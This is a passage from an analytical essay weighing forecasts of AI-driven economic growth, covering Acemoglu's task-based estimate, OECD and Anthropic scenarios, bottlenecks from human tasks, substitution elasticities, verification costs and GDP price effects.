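In slides for a May 2026 talk with the same title as the essay, Jones wrote, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" His example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. In the slides' newer results, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent instead of just under 10. Jones added that changes can still be very large if they take 30 years instead of 5, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

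In a passage that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI links 8/21/2026*, Jones calls his perspective "inherently speculative" and expects it to prove wrong in many respects.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas share Jones's optimism about what AI will be able to do. Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish and think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They also accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labor. But they argue that double-digit growth within the next 10 to 15 years would require five assumptions to hold at once:

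1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents driven by AI don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

The second assumption is the least obvious. An industry's contribution to economic growth is roughly its growth rate times its share of spending. If automated goods make up 20 percent of spending and their output grows by 50 percent a year, they add 10 percentage points to growth. But people may not want ever more of those goods. If falling prices cut the goods' share of spending to 5 percent, the same 50 percent growth in output adds only 2.5 points.

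Moll and Imas list several reasons spending could stay tied to slower-growing parts of the economy. Some jobs are too messy to automate fully, some services are valuable because a person provides them, and some goods need scarce physical inputs such as land. Any such good or service can slow growth if consumers want it and producing it still requires something AI can't supply cheaply.

They expect at least some of the five assumptions to fail, so their baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent. They stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. They have also bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

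Moll and Imas don't assign probabilities to the five assumptions, and the assumptions are not independent. AI that could automate research, for instance, would probably also spread faster through the rest of the economy. Treating the assumptions as independent can make an outcome that requires all five look very unlikely. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only a third of the time.

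The fifth assumption isn't strictly necessary either. Erdil and Besiroglu's digital-worker calculation reaches about 30 percent growth with technology fixed, and GATE exceeds 30 percent without technical progress outside AI. Both results rely on very fast automation and heavy investment, so they depend even more on the first and third assumptions. Moll and Imas have a stronger case for doubting that those two assumptions will hold by 2040 than for requiring all five.

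Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so their argument covers only the years to around 2041. That leaves nearly six decades of the century for growth to pass 30 percent. A person could therefore accept everything they say about the 2030s and still consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not.

### Models that land between 10 and 20 percent

Several forecasts and scenarios are well above Moll and Imas's baseline but below 30 percent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, based on a model that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

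In the model, AI's direct effect on productivity is approximately the product of four numbers: labor's share of income, the share of people's tasks that AI affects, the share of that work in which people use AI, and the saving each time they do. In the middle scenario, called substantial change, these are 0.6, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 in 2030, which gives a productivity gain of about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because businesses also add capital.

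| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Less than half a point above normal by 2030 |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | About twice the normal rate |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 15% a year by 2030 |

The extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* would be far outside historical experience. AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work, which the paper says would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. By 2030, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Yet AI's total contribution to output by then is only about as large as a single year of growth at 30 percent.

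Three features of the model keep growth below 30 percent. AI affects only cognitive work, so construction, nursing and other physical jobs still depend on people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so extra cognitive work can't easily replace physical work, and those jobs limit growth. The supply of capital also rises by only 3 percent when the price businesses pay to use it rises by 1 percent, although the new AI workers need a great deal of capital.

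Research adds very little to growth by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Research spending rises with GDP and ends up about a third higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate returns to research at 0.35, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.32, so a permanent increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent. But the gains take decades to accumulate, and the stock is only 0.6 percent higher by 2030. The scenario still reaches 15 percent growth, which is further evidence that Moll and Imas's fifth assumption is not necessary for double-digit growth.

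AI could push growth above the model's 15 percent figure, because the model leaves out advanced robots and some of the feedback between research and automation. The omission of robots is the main reason the model stops at 2030. Korinek and colleagues say the model cannot produce explosive growth driven by research, and that its estimates of AI's effects on innovation are probably a lower bound. They also attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

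Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, then ran their answers through the model. Typical answers gave results close to the substantial scenario, and about 10 percent of respondents held views in line with the extreme one. These results help show what the public's expectations would imply, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve.

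In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 baseline scenario, machines learn to do every task within 20 years, and growth reaches about 18 percent a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a version of this scenario in which growth stays at the same rate from 2045 onward.

Human work doesn't limit growth here, because none is needed. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's digital-worker calculation, growth settles at a constant rate that depends on how much people save and how much each machine produces. The gap between 18 and 30 percent therefore comes more from different values for those two quantities than from different assumptions about how the economy works.

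The gap between 18 and 30 percent growth isn't large, either. If 5 percent of machines wear out each year and people keep saving the same share of output, a 50 percent increase in what each machine produces would raise growth from 18 percent to just under 30 percent. Two or three decades of ordinary technical progress could produce that gain, and automated research could produce it sooner. Jones and Tonetti list Korinek and Suh among the economists who have highlighted the possibility of explosive growth.

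### How long a bottleneck lasts

The main reply to Jones and Tonetti is that a bottleneck slows growth only while it lasts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to different views on whether bottlenecks are a serious constraint. Jones and Tonetti accept part of the reply, because in their model the loop between automation and research eventually overcomes the bottlenecks unless some essential tasks stay human forever. They disagree with the optimists mainly about when the last important tasks will be automated.

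The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the difference from Jones to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around the end of this decade, while Jones's slow case implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on.

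The evidence for such an early date is thin. It consists mostly of rapid progress on tests of cognitive work, which Bayesian Investor extrapolates to physical work, and some promising research on robot dexterity. But the reply is right that a century of data on machines built for single purposes may be a poor guide to machines that can learn almost any job. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from such machines.

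Bayesian Investor also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once the bottlenecks are no longer human. This goes too far because, in Jones and Tonetti's model, anything essential that improves slowly limits output, whether or not a person supplies it. The blogger expects energy to be one such limit after 2030, and a low elasticity would make an energy shortage more damaging.

In a 2026 model by Davidson and three colleagues, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough, according to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

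Growth could exceed 30 percent in a year even with a permanent bottleneck. Suppose machines become infinitely good at 95 percent of tasks and people do the other 5 percent forever. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level, and growth then fades. No real machine is infinitely good, so this is the most that automating those tasks alone could add. Spread over 30 years, the rise would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth. Over five years, it would add about 29 percentage points, enough to pass 30 percent when combined with ordinary growth.

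## The case that AI will raise growth only modestly

Many economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and about 1 percentage point to annual growth over the next decade. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) defines such a technology as one that spreads widely, keeps improving, and leads to many related inventions. A general-purpose technology can raise productivity for decades without making growth unusually fast in any single year.

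### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. The estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, according to which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of the economy. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2 percent.

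For AI the calculation has four inputs:

1. AI could do most of the work in about 20 percent of the economy's tasks.
2. Businesses will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI cuts the labor cost of these tasks by 27 percent.
4. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent.

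Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a rise in TFP of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu's first draft, in 2024, gave 0.71 percent, the result with a labor share of 57 percent. GDP would rise by more than TFP because businesses would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts Acemoglu's estimate of the rise in GDP at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

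Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high. The early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have results anyone can judge, such as writing a short business document. Many other tasks, such as choosing a treatment for a patient with several illnesses, depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers his estimate to less than 0.53 percent.

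The inputs are rough estimates. The 27 percent saving is the average result of two experiments from 2023, in which AI assistants raised output by 14 percent in customer service and speed by 40 percent in professional writing. The 23 percent comes from a study of software that interprets images, and that study may be a poor guide to software that writes and reasons. But the conclusion about the decade can hold even if the inputs are far off. If the first three inputs were all twice as high, TFP would still rise by only 5.3 percent in ten years.

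### Higher estimates from the same method

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into the same formula and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with Acemoglu's and with those in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
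|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Rise in TFP | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 13.4% in six years |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are only 1.07 to 3 times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply. (Korinek and colleagues measure the saving in logarithms, so the percentages in their column don't multiply exactly to the result.)

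Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, disagree partly because they read the same scale differently. Both start from a study that scored tasks by how much of the work AI could do. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, explains that Acemoglu counted only tasks in which AI could do at least 90 percent of the work. Acemoglu had read a score of 0.5 as meaning that AI could do half of a task, but the study gave that score to tasks in which AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work. Arnon includes these tasks and finds that 40 percent of the economy is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure.

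Arnon projects that AI's boost to productivity growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 points in 2032. Growth will then return almost to its old rate as businesses run out of new places to use AI, so nearly all of the gain is a higher level of productivity and GDP rather than lasting faster growth. Both would be 1.5 percent higher in 2035 and 3.7 percent higher in 2075 than without AI.

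Economists at the OECD are more optimistic. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. A follow-up by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, assumes that AI raises productivity by 30 percent in the tasks where firms use it. AI spreads at the pace of electricity in the slow scenario, of computers and the internet in the medium one, and of mobile phones in the fast one. Across these scenarios, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in output per worker in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and professional services are a smaller part of the economy.

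None of these results comes near 30 percent growth, and the method could hardly produce it. Even if AI could do every task, businesses used it for all of them, and it cut labor costs to zero, Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 53.5 percent, or about 4.4 percent a year over a decade. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is reliable only for small changes. It also treats AI as a way of making existing work cheaper, and leaves out the feedback in which people use the extra output to buy more AI workers. It is reasonable for estimating the effects of partial automation over ten years, but its low results are not evidence about full automation.

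### What the forecasters say in 2026

These estimates describe AI as it was between 2023 and 2025. The OECD's measure of which tasks AI can speed up starts with the language models of 2023, though its medium and fast scenarios add software built on them. The writing experiment in Acemoglu's average used ChatGPT-3.5. Developers have since built AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own. CuencaHighLife's *Nobel Prize-winning economist remains skeptical that AI will replace human workers*, an interview with Acemoglu, lists agents among the biggest technical advances since his paper.

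Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June that Acemoglu still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55 percent over the decade, with businesses profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. In April he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026). By October he wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities". But in posts collected by Gans (2026), he suggested that AI companies might be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He considers real intelligence to be general and well adapted to its surroundings.

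The OECD's estimates have changed a little. A later version of *Miracle or Myth?*, quoted by the blogger himaginary in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), raises the range for TFP growth to 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD paper that adds the effects of international trade, gives a central range of 0.1 to 0.95 points for growth in income per person, depending on the country. In December 2026 the OECD put the possible gain in annual productivity growth at 0.2 to 0.6 points if people used AI more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). It added that AI could raise growth by more than the OECD currently projects.

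The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects still less from AI. It forecasts that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*. Carollo and colleagues, who work at the Federal Reserve, found that AI's effect on total productivity was still small in mid-2026. American productivity growth had recently picked up, but they attribute this mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

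Small effects so far are only weak evidence against explosive growth, since even that would probably begin with several years in which few firms used AI intensively. The age of the inputs is a more serious problem, because an estimate based on the AI of late 2026 would surely include more exposed tasks and larger savings per task.

Yet better AI would not by itself raise growth much. Suppose AI could affect every task and cut its labor cost by 80 percent, but businesses used it for only 23 percent of the work. Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 9.8 percent over ten years, or just under 1 percent a year. The 23 percent would be too low, because more capable AI would be profitable in more places. Still, a forecaster can think AI will be very capable and expect only modest growth for a decade, as long as adoption is slow.

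### Electricity, cars and computers

The broadest support for the modest view comes from history. Growth has held steady at 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Jones takes this as a reason to expect a slow acceleration. Economists with a more modest view conclude that AI will only keep growth at that rate, as electricity, cars and computers did before it.

Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that information technology contributed 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in American output per worker during the computer boom of the mid-1990s. Their fastest scenario for AI, at 1.3 points, falls in the same range. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) puts the gain to the United States from a boom of that size at 13 percent of GDP, or $4.16 trillion, after ten years.

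But a technology can contribute a percentage point to growth without raising the growth rate by that much, because older technologies contribute less as they mature and the new one may only offset that decline. If AI adds 1 point while the contribution from earlier computing falls by 0.7, growth rises by 0.3 points. Forecasts that add AI's contribution to the usual growth rate assume that the usual rate would continue without AI.

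Past technologies also took a long time to raise productivity, because people had to reorganize their work around them. The economic historian Paul David described how this happened with electricity in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s. Many owners had first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else in place. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work. The OECD finds that most firms that have adopted AI have yet to reorganize their business around it, so they are at a stage like that of the factories that had replaced only the steam engine.

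The main reply is that none of these technologies made it possible to accumulate labor as we accumulate machines. A truck needed a driver, and a computer needed someone to decide what to do with it. Erdil and Besiroglu's theory therefore predicts steady growth for an economy that can reinvest in machines but not in workers. AI that could do whole jobs would remove that limit.

The reply is convincing about full automation, but it doesn't show that full automation will happen. Earlier machines took over much of people's work, and people moved to tasks that the machines couldn't do. AI may also leave people with essential work, and the old pattern could then continue. Acemoglu himself says that nobody yet knows where the new tasks for people will come from.

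### Organizations as the limit

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect slow change for a different reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

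They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. One reason for caution is what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Acemoglu made a similar distinction between easy and hard tasks in 2024, before AI had become so strong at mathematics and programming. Progress in those fields is weaker evidence against him than it may appear, because their results are unusually easy to check.

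Slow organizational change could keep annual growth from ever reaching 30 percent, even if AI completely transforms the economy by 2100. If AI made the world ten times as rich over 50 years, growth would average 4.7 percent a year. The same gain over eight years would require growth of 33 percent a year.

This argument is strongest while people and AI work together, because people have to learn new roles and managers have to redesign jobs. It is weaker for a new company that uses AI for nearly everything and has few habits to change. Such a company would still depend on human customers, suppliers and officials, but it could grow at the expense of slower rivals. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's position is therefore stronger for the next decade or two than for an economy in which AI runs many firms.

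### The next decade and the rest of the century

The estimates by Acemoglu, the OECD and the Congressional Budget Office each cover about ten years and give no probability for explosive growth by 2100. Arnon's projection extends to 2075, but it assumes AI will affect only about 15 percent of the economy two decades from now and leaves out any effect of AI on innovation. It is better understood as a projection of what today's kind of AI will do as it spreads than as a forecast of AI in 2075.

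A modest forecast for the century also depends on the assumption that people will keep doing most work. If they do, world growth would be about 4 to 5 percent a year even if AI added 1.3 percentage points annually until 2100, the OECD's highest figure. The ten-year estimates provide little evidence for or against that assumption because they start from measurements of what AI could already do.

Acemoglu's ten-year forecast ends around 2034, about a decade before Erdil expects AI that can do all remote work, so both could be right. A slow decade would still lower the odds of explosive growth this century somewhat, because it would leave less time before 2100 and explosive growth would then depend on cheap digital workers arriving later and spreading quickly.

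## How far the work left to humans would hold growth down

People might keep some work even if AI becomes able to do nearly everything else. How much this would limit growth depends on how much work they keep, how essential it is to the rest of the economy, and whether people who lose their jobs can help with it. Erdil and Besiroglu quantify this limit with a short formula. Jones and Tonetti's model contains the same formula, so the two pairs of researchers disagree mainly about which values to use in it.

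### A ceiling on output

Suppose that an economy performs many equally important tasks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, its output is

*Y* = *A* × (the average of *I*^*ρ* across all tasks)^(1/*ρ*),

where *A* is productivity and *I* is the input to a task, meaning the people and equipment that do it. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *ρ* is negative, the elasticity is below one and the tasks complement each other, like baking and delivery in the bakery. A *ρ* of −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5, and a *ρ* of −2 gives one third.

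At first, people and equipment are spread evenly across tasks, so *I* equals 1 for each task and output equals *A*. Then machines become able to do unlimited amounts of all tasks except a fraction *f*, which people still do.

1. Because *ρ* is negative, *I*^*ρ* falls to zero for the automated tasks as *I* becomes huge. Only the human tasks still count, and the average becomes *f* × *I*^*ρ*.
2. Raising this to the power 1/*ρ* gives output of *A* × *f*^(1/*ρ*) × *I*, where *I* is now the input to each human task.
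3. If all the displaced people and equipment move to the human tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/*f* times as much input as before. Output is then *A* × *f*^((1−*ρ*)/*ρ*).

With 10 percent of tasks left to people and a *ρ* of −1, output rises 100-fold. It would rise tenfold if everyone stayed in their current tasks. It rises another tenfold because workers and equipment move from the automated tasks to the human ones, giving each human task ten times as many workers and ten times as much equipment.

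In a less favorable case, people still do 25 percent of tasks (*f* = 0.25) and *ρ* is −2. Output then rises eightfold if people and equipment move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they don't move, output rises by a factor of *f*^(1/*ρ*), which means it only doubles.

With 5 percent of tasks left to people and Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold if no workers moved from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If all of them moved, it would rise 72-fold.

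Reality would fall in between. A displaced accountant could learn to look after children but probably not to perform surgery, and most factory equipment would be useless for either. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett considered a case in which AI automates only remote work, which Barnett puts at 34 percent of American job tasks, and half of the displaced workers switch to in-person jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, American GDP roughly doubles. The formula gives a 1.5-fold rise if none switch and a 2.3-fold rise if all do.

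Gains are smaller if machines' output is limited. In the 100-fold case, output rises 53-fold if machines supply only 100 times as much of each automated task as people did, and tenfold if they supply ten times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, compared with a human workforce of billions. The large gains would therefore not come until companies had built far more chips, however good the software was.

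The ceiling can also rise, because it is proportional to what people get done on the human tasks. A tool that made people twice as productive at those tasks would double it. Coey expects companies to aim their research at these tasks because the rewards would be greatest there, and points out that people and AI may do many of them together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, new ideas improve all tasks at once, and either a person or a machine does each task alone. Coey offers these points as suggestions for better models and has not built one.

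Erdil and Besiroglu give this argument less weight than their others. They say they have no good information about *f*, and that the argument doesn't show it should be below 25 percent. The argument is useful as a fallback because output could rise a great deal even if people kept some essential work.

### How easily one task can replace another

Most estimates of the elasticity come from studies of capital and labor. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this range to suggest that economists would probably consider a *ρ* below −2 implausible.

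Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) found lower values in a larger review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*. The 3,186 estimates of the elasticity they collected from 121 studies averaged 0.9, but the average fell to 0.3 once they corrected for several problems, including the tendency of researchers and journals to publish some results more readily than others. This publication bias explained at least half of the drop. An elasticity of 0.3 means a *ρ* of about −2.3, just outside the range that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible.

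The table applies the formula to a range of elasticities, with unlimited machine output on the automated tasks.

| Elasticity between tasks | 25% human, nobody moves | 25% human, everyone moves | 10% human, nobody moves | 10% human, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | No gain | 4-fold | No gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.8-fold | 7-fold | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 16-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
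| 0.7 | 25-fold | 100-fold | 215-fold | 2,150-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.87, the top of Knoblach and colleagues' range, the formula gives a nearly 50 million-fold rise in output if people keep 10 percent of tasks and all workers move to them. This figure should not be taken literally. At elasticities this high, output is limited by how much the machines can do, and the human tasks hardly constrain it.

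When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, its exact value matters less than whether workers can move to the tasks left to humans. If everyone can move, output rises at least fourfold when a quarter of tasks stay human and at least tenfold when a tenth do, even if no task can replace any other. If nobody can move and the elasticity is 0.3, output rises less than threefold in either case.

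Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor may not apply to tasks at all. When machines get cheaper, businesses use more of them for the tasks machines already do and also give them tasks that people used to do. Both responses make capital look like a good substitute for labor. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the capital–labor figure as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, which is one reason they use 0.3.

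Erdil and Besiroglu's use of the higher range has a serious problem: it counts part of the gain from automation twice. Their formula already accounts for automation through *f*, the share of tasks still done by humans, and the higher elasticities also include the effect of automating new tasks.

The equipment in these studies also ranges from trucks to computers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that an elasticity estimated for the whole economy covers too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI, and that the elasticity within a firm or industry may be quite different.

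There is little direct evidence on how easily one task can substitute for another. *Tasks at Work*, by Daron Acemoglu, Fredric Kong and Pascual Restrepo, uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and 0.3 between sectors, according to a summary on the website Empirical Economics of AI. Both numbers come from earlier research.

Barnett thinks the elasticity between remote and in-person work is far higher, probably well above one, in which case there would be no ceiling. His main evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when about a third of American workers began working from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. Fitting the model to American data gave him an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against trusting the exact number. He also cites a review of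 682 estimates for skilled and unskilled labor, which suggests a value of about 4 after correcting for publication bias.

The pandemic is weak evidence that more of one kind of work, such as accounting, can make up for less of another, such as plumbing. It mostly showed that people could do the same tasks in a different place, as accountants did when they worked from home. Barnett raises a version of this objection himself and replies that if so much work can be done remotely, automating it would still have a very large effect.

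An elasticity measured over small changes may also not hold over large ones. A clinic can replace some visits with video calls, so adding a few remote doctors saves a lot of in-person work. But once every suitable appointment has moved online, even a thousand times as many remote doctors can't set a broken leg. The elasticity might fall from well above one to well below it.

A value of 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore more defensible than 0.7 for an economy where humans keep doing a fixed set of essential tasks. But a value that low makes bottlenecks severe only if those tasks are numerous or hard for displaced workers to learn.

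### Goods that people want from other people

Some work might stay human because customers want a person to do it. Computers have long played better chess than any human, but people still pay to watch the best human players. Erdil and Besiroglu mention therapy and teaching as services where many people may still prefer a human, however good AI becomes.

They use the same formula to test whether a taste for human-made goods could block explosive growth, replacing tasks in production with goods that people consume. They prefer to assume that people would value 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks only from a human, and that the elasticity of substitution between goods is 0.7. Output could then rise by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 10,000, so they conclude that this taste is very unlikely to block explosive growth.

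Their comparison with the past makes this sound more ordinary than it is. They say world output has probably grown by a similar factor since the Industrial Revolution, but in the Roodman series that opened the discussion of growth, output rose only about 100-fold between 1820 and 2019.

They also give no data for the 5 to 10 percent or for the elasticity of 0.7. If the elasticity is 0.3 and people make 10 percent of goods, the factor of 1,000 or more falls to 27 when workers move into making those goods, and to 2.7 when none do.

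More workers might not help, either. Ten times as many nurses could give patients ten times as much attention, which many patients would value. But ten times as many professional chess players would not make the world championship ten times as valuable, because its value comes partly from having only one winner. Goods whose value depends on rank or rarity would therefore limit growth like tasks that no additional workers can move into.

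A job can also survive automation without limiting growth. Fortune (2026) describes a model by Restrepo, an economist at Yale, in which AI eventually does all the work that is essential for growth. People still do other work, but the economy grows by adding computing power whether or not they do it. Wages then stop rising with GDP, because an employer will pay a person no more than the cost of the computing that could replace them.

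A preference for human-made goods holds growth down only if people who can't get more of them gain little from having more of everything else. That may well be true of care for a frightened child or a dying parent, but it may not be true of live music, since a listener can enjoy recordings, films and travel instead. Nobody has measured how much of the economy is of each kind, and the shares could change as people grow up used to AI.

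Erdil and Besiroglu add that if AI systems could own property and spend money, their purchases would also affect prices and measured output, and the systems might not care whether a human had made what they bought. Giving AI systems these rights would require a large change in the law, so this possibility is a weak reason to dismiss the objection.

### Checking what AI produces

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that once AI can do most work cheaply, the bottleneck on growth will instead be how much of that work people can check.

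In a model by Catalini and colleagues, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and only work that people can reliably check creates value. The researchers use this to explain why chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code became popular first, since users can judge their output in seconds.

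The time people spend checking AI's work could tightly limit output. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours to do and half an hour to check. If AI does the job and people only check it, each person can complete 20 times as many jobs. The formula gives the same result when 5 percent of the work is left to humans, the elasticity is zero and everyone moves into checking. If checking takes five hours, output only doubles, and if it takes the full ten, AI adds nothing.

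A person can check a picture in a moment, but may need months to find out whether a business strategy was sound. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become more of a problem as AI takes on longer and more important jobs. They also warn that the supply of qualified checkers could shrink, because experts usually learn by doing routine work when they are young, and AI may take over that work first. This is a good reason to doubt that displaced workers could all move into checking.

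AI could do much of the checking, but Catalini and colleagues consider this a dangerous shortcut, because AI systems may share the same blind spots and give people false confidence. The warning is fair when one model reviews another's work, but it applies less to work that a simple mechanical test can judge, such as whether a program gives the right answers or a motor delivers its rated power. People also don't need to check everything. A manufacturer can inspect one item in a hundred and insure the rest, and Catalini and colleagues expect insuring the results of AI's work to become a large business.

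*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives people a related role, managing AI. It builds up from individual firms to an economy in which this work is one input, alongside manual labor and capital. The elasticity of substitution between these inputs is below one, so a shortage of people to manage AI would hold back output even if the other inputs were plentiful. But the paper assumes this low elasticity, so its account of what the bottleneck would do is not evidence that the bottleneck exists.

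Too little checking of AI's work might not slow measured growth at all. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies would profit from using unverified AI work while other people bore much of the risk. In their worst case, a "Hollow Economy", recorded output grows explosively, but much of it fails to give people what they want. If national statistics counted this output at face value, growth could pass 30 percent while many people gained little. A shortage of checking would limit measured growth more where customers or the law require checks, as they may when safety depends on human supervision.

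### Why very cheap goods count for little in GDP

Any lasting bottleneck would also affect measured GDP growth. Moll and Imas warn that because GDP weights each product by its price, falling prices can offset large increases in output.

In a hypothetical economy that produces only translations and haircuts, people start out spending half their money on each, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. AI then raises the output of translations by 50 percent a year, while the number of haircuts stays the same.

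| Translations compared with the start | Price of a translation compared with a haircut | Share of spending on translations | GDP growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | 50% | 20% |
| 10 times | One hundredth | 9% | 3% |
| 100 times | One ten-thousandth | 1% | 0.3% |

The output of translations grows at the same rate in every row. It rises tenfold in less than six years, but by then GDP growth has fallen from 20 percent to 3 percent, and GDP never doubles. If hairdressers became 2 percent more productive every year, GDP growth would eventually settle close to 2 percent.

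Agriculture once made up most of the economy in many countries, but after centuries of rising productivity it accounts for only 1 to 2 percent of American GDP. Barnett contrasts this with British textiles during the Industrial Revolution, when machines made cloth much cheaper and people bought so much more of it that the industry's share of the economy rose. AI's effect on GDP would depend heavily on whether demand for the goods it makes cheaper responds as demand for cloth did or as demand for food did.

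The result also depends on which prices statisticians use. At the original prices, the economy of translations and haircuts would still be growing by almost 50 percent a year in the last row. Statistical agencies regularly update the prices they use because old ones become misleading. If translations were 100 times as plentiful, for example, hardly anyone would pay the original price for one more.

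Erdil and Besiroglu show that in a model of this kind, GDP rises in exact proportion to how well off consumers are, so the slow growth in this example is real and not a mistake in the statistics. Translations count for less in GDP because people who have a hundred times as many of them value another haircut more than another translation.

### What the statistics could miss

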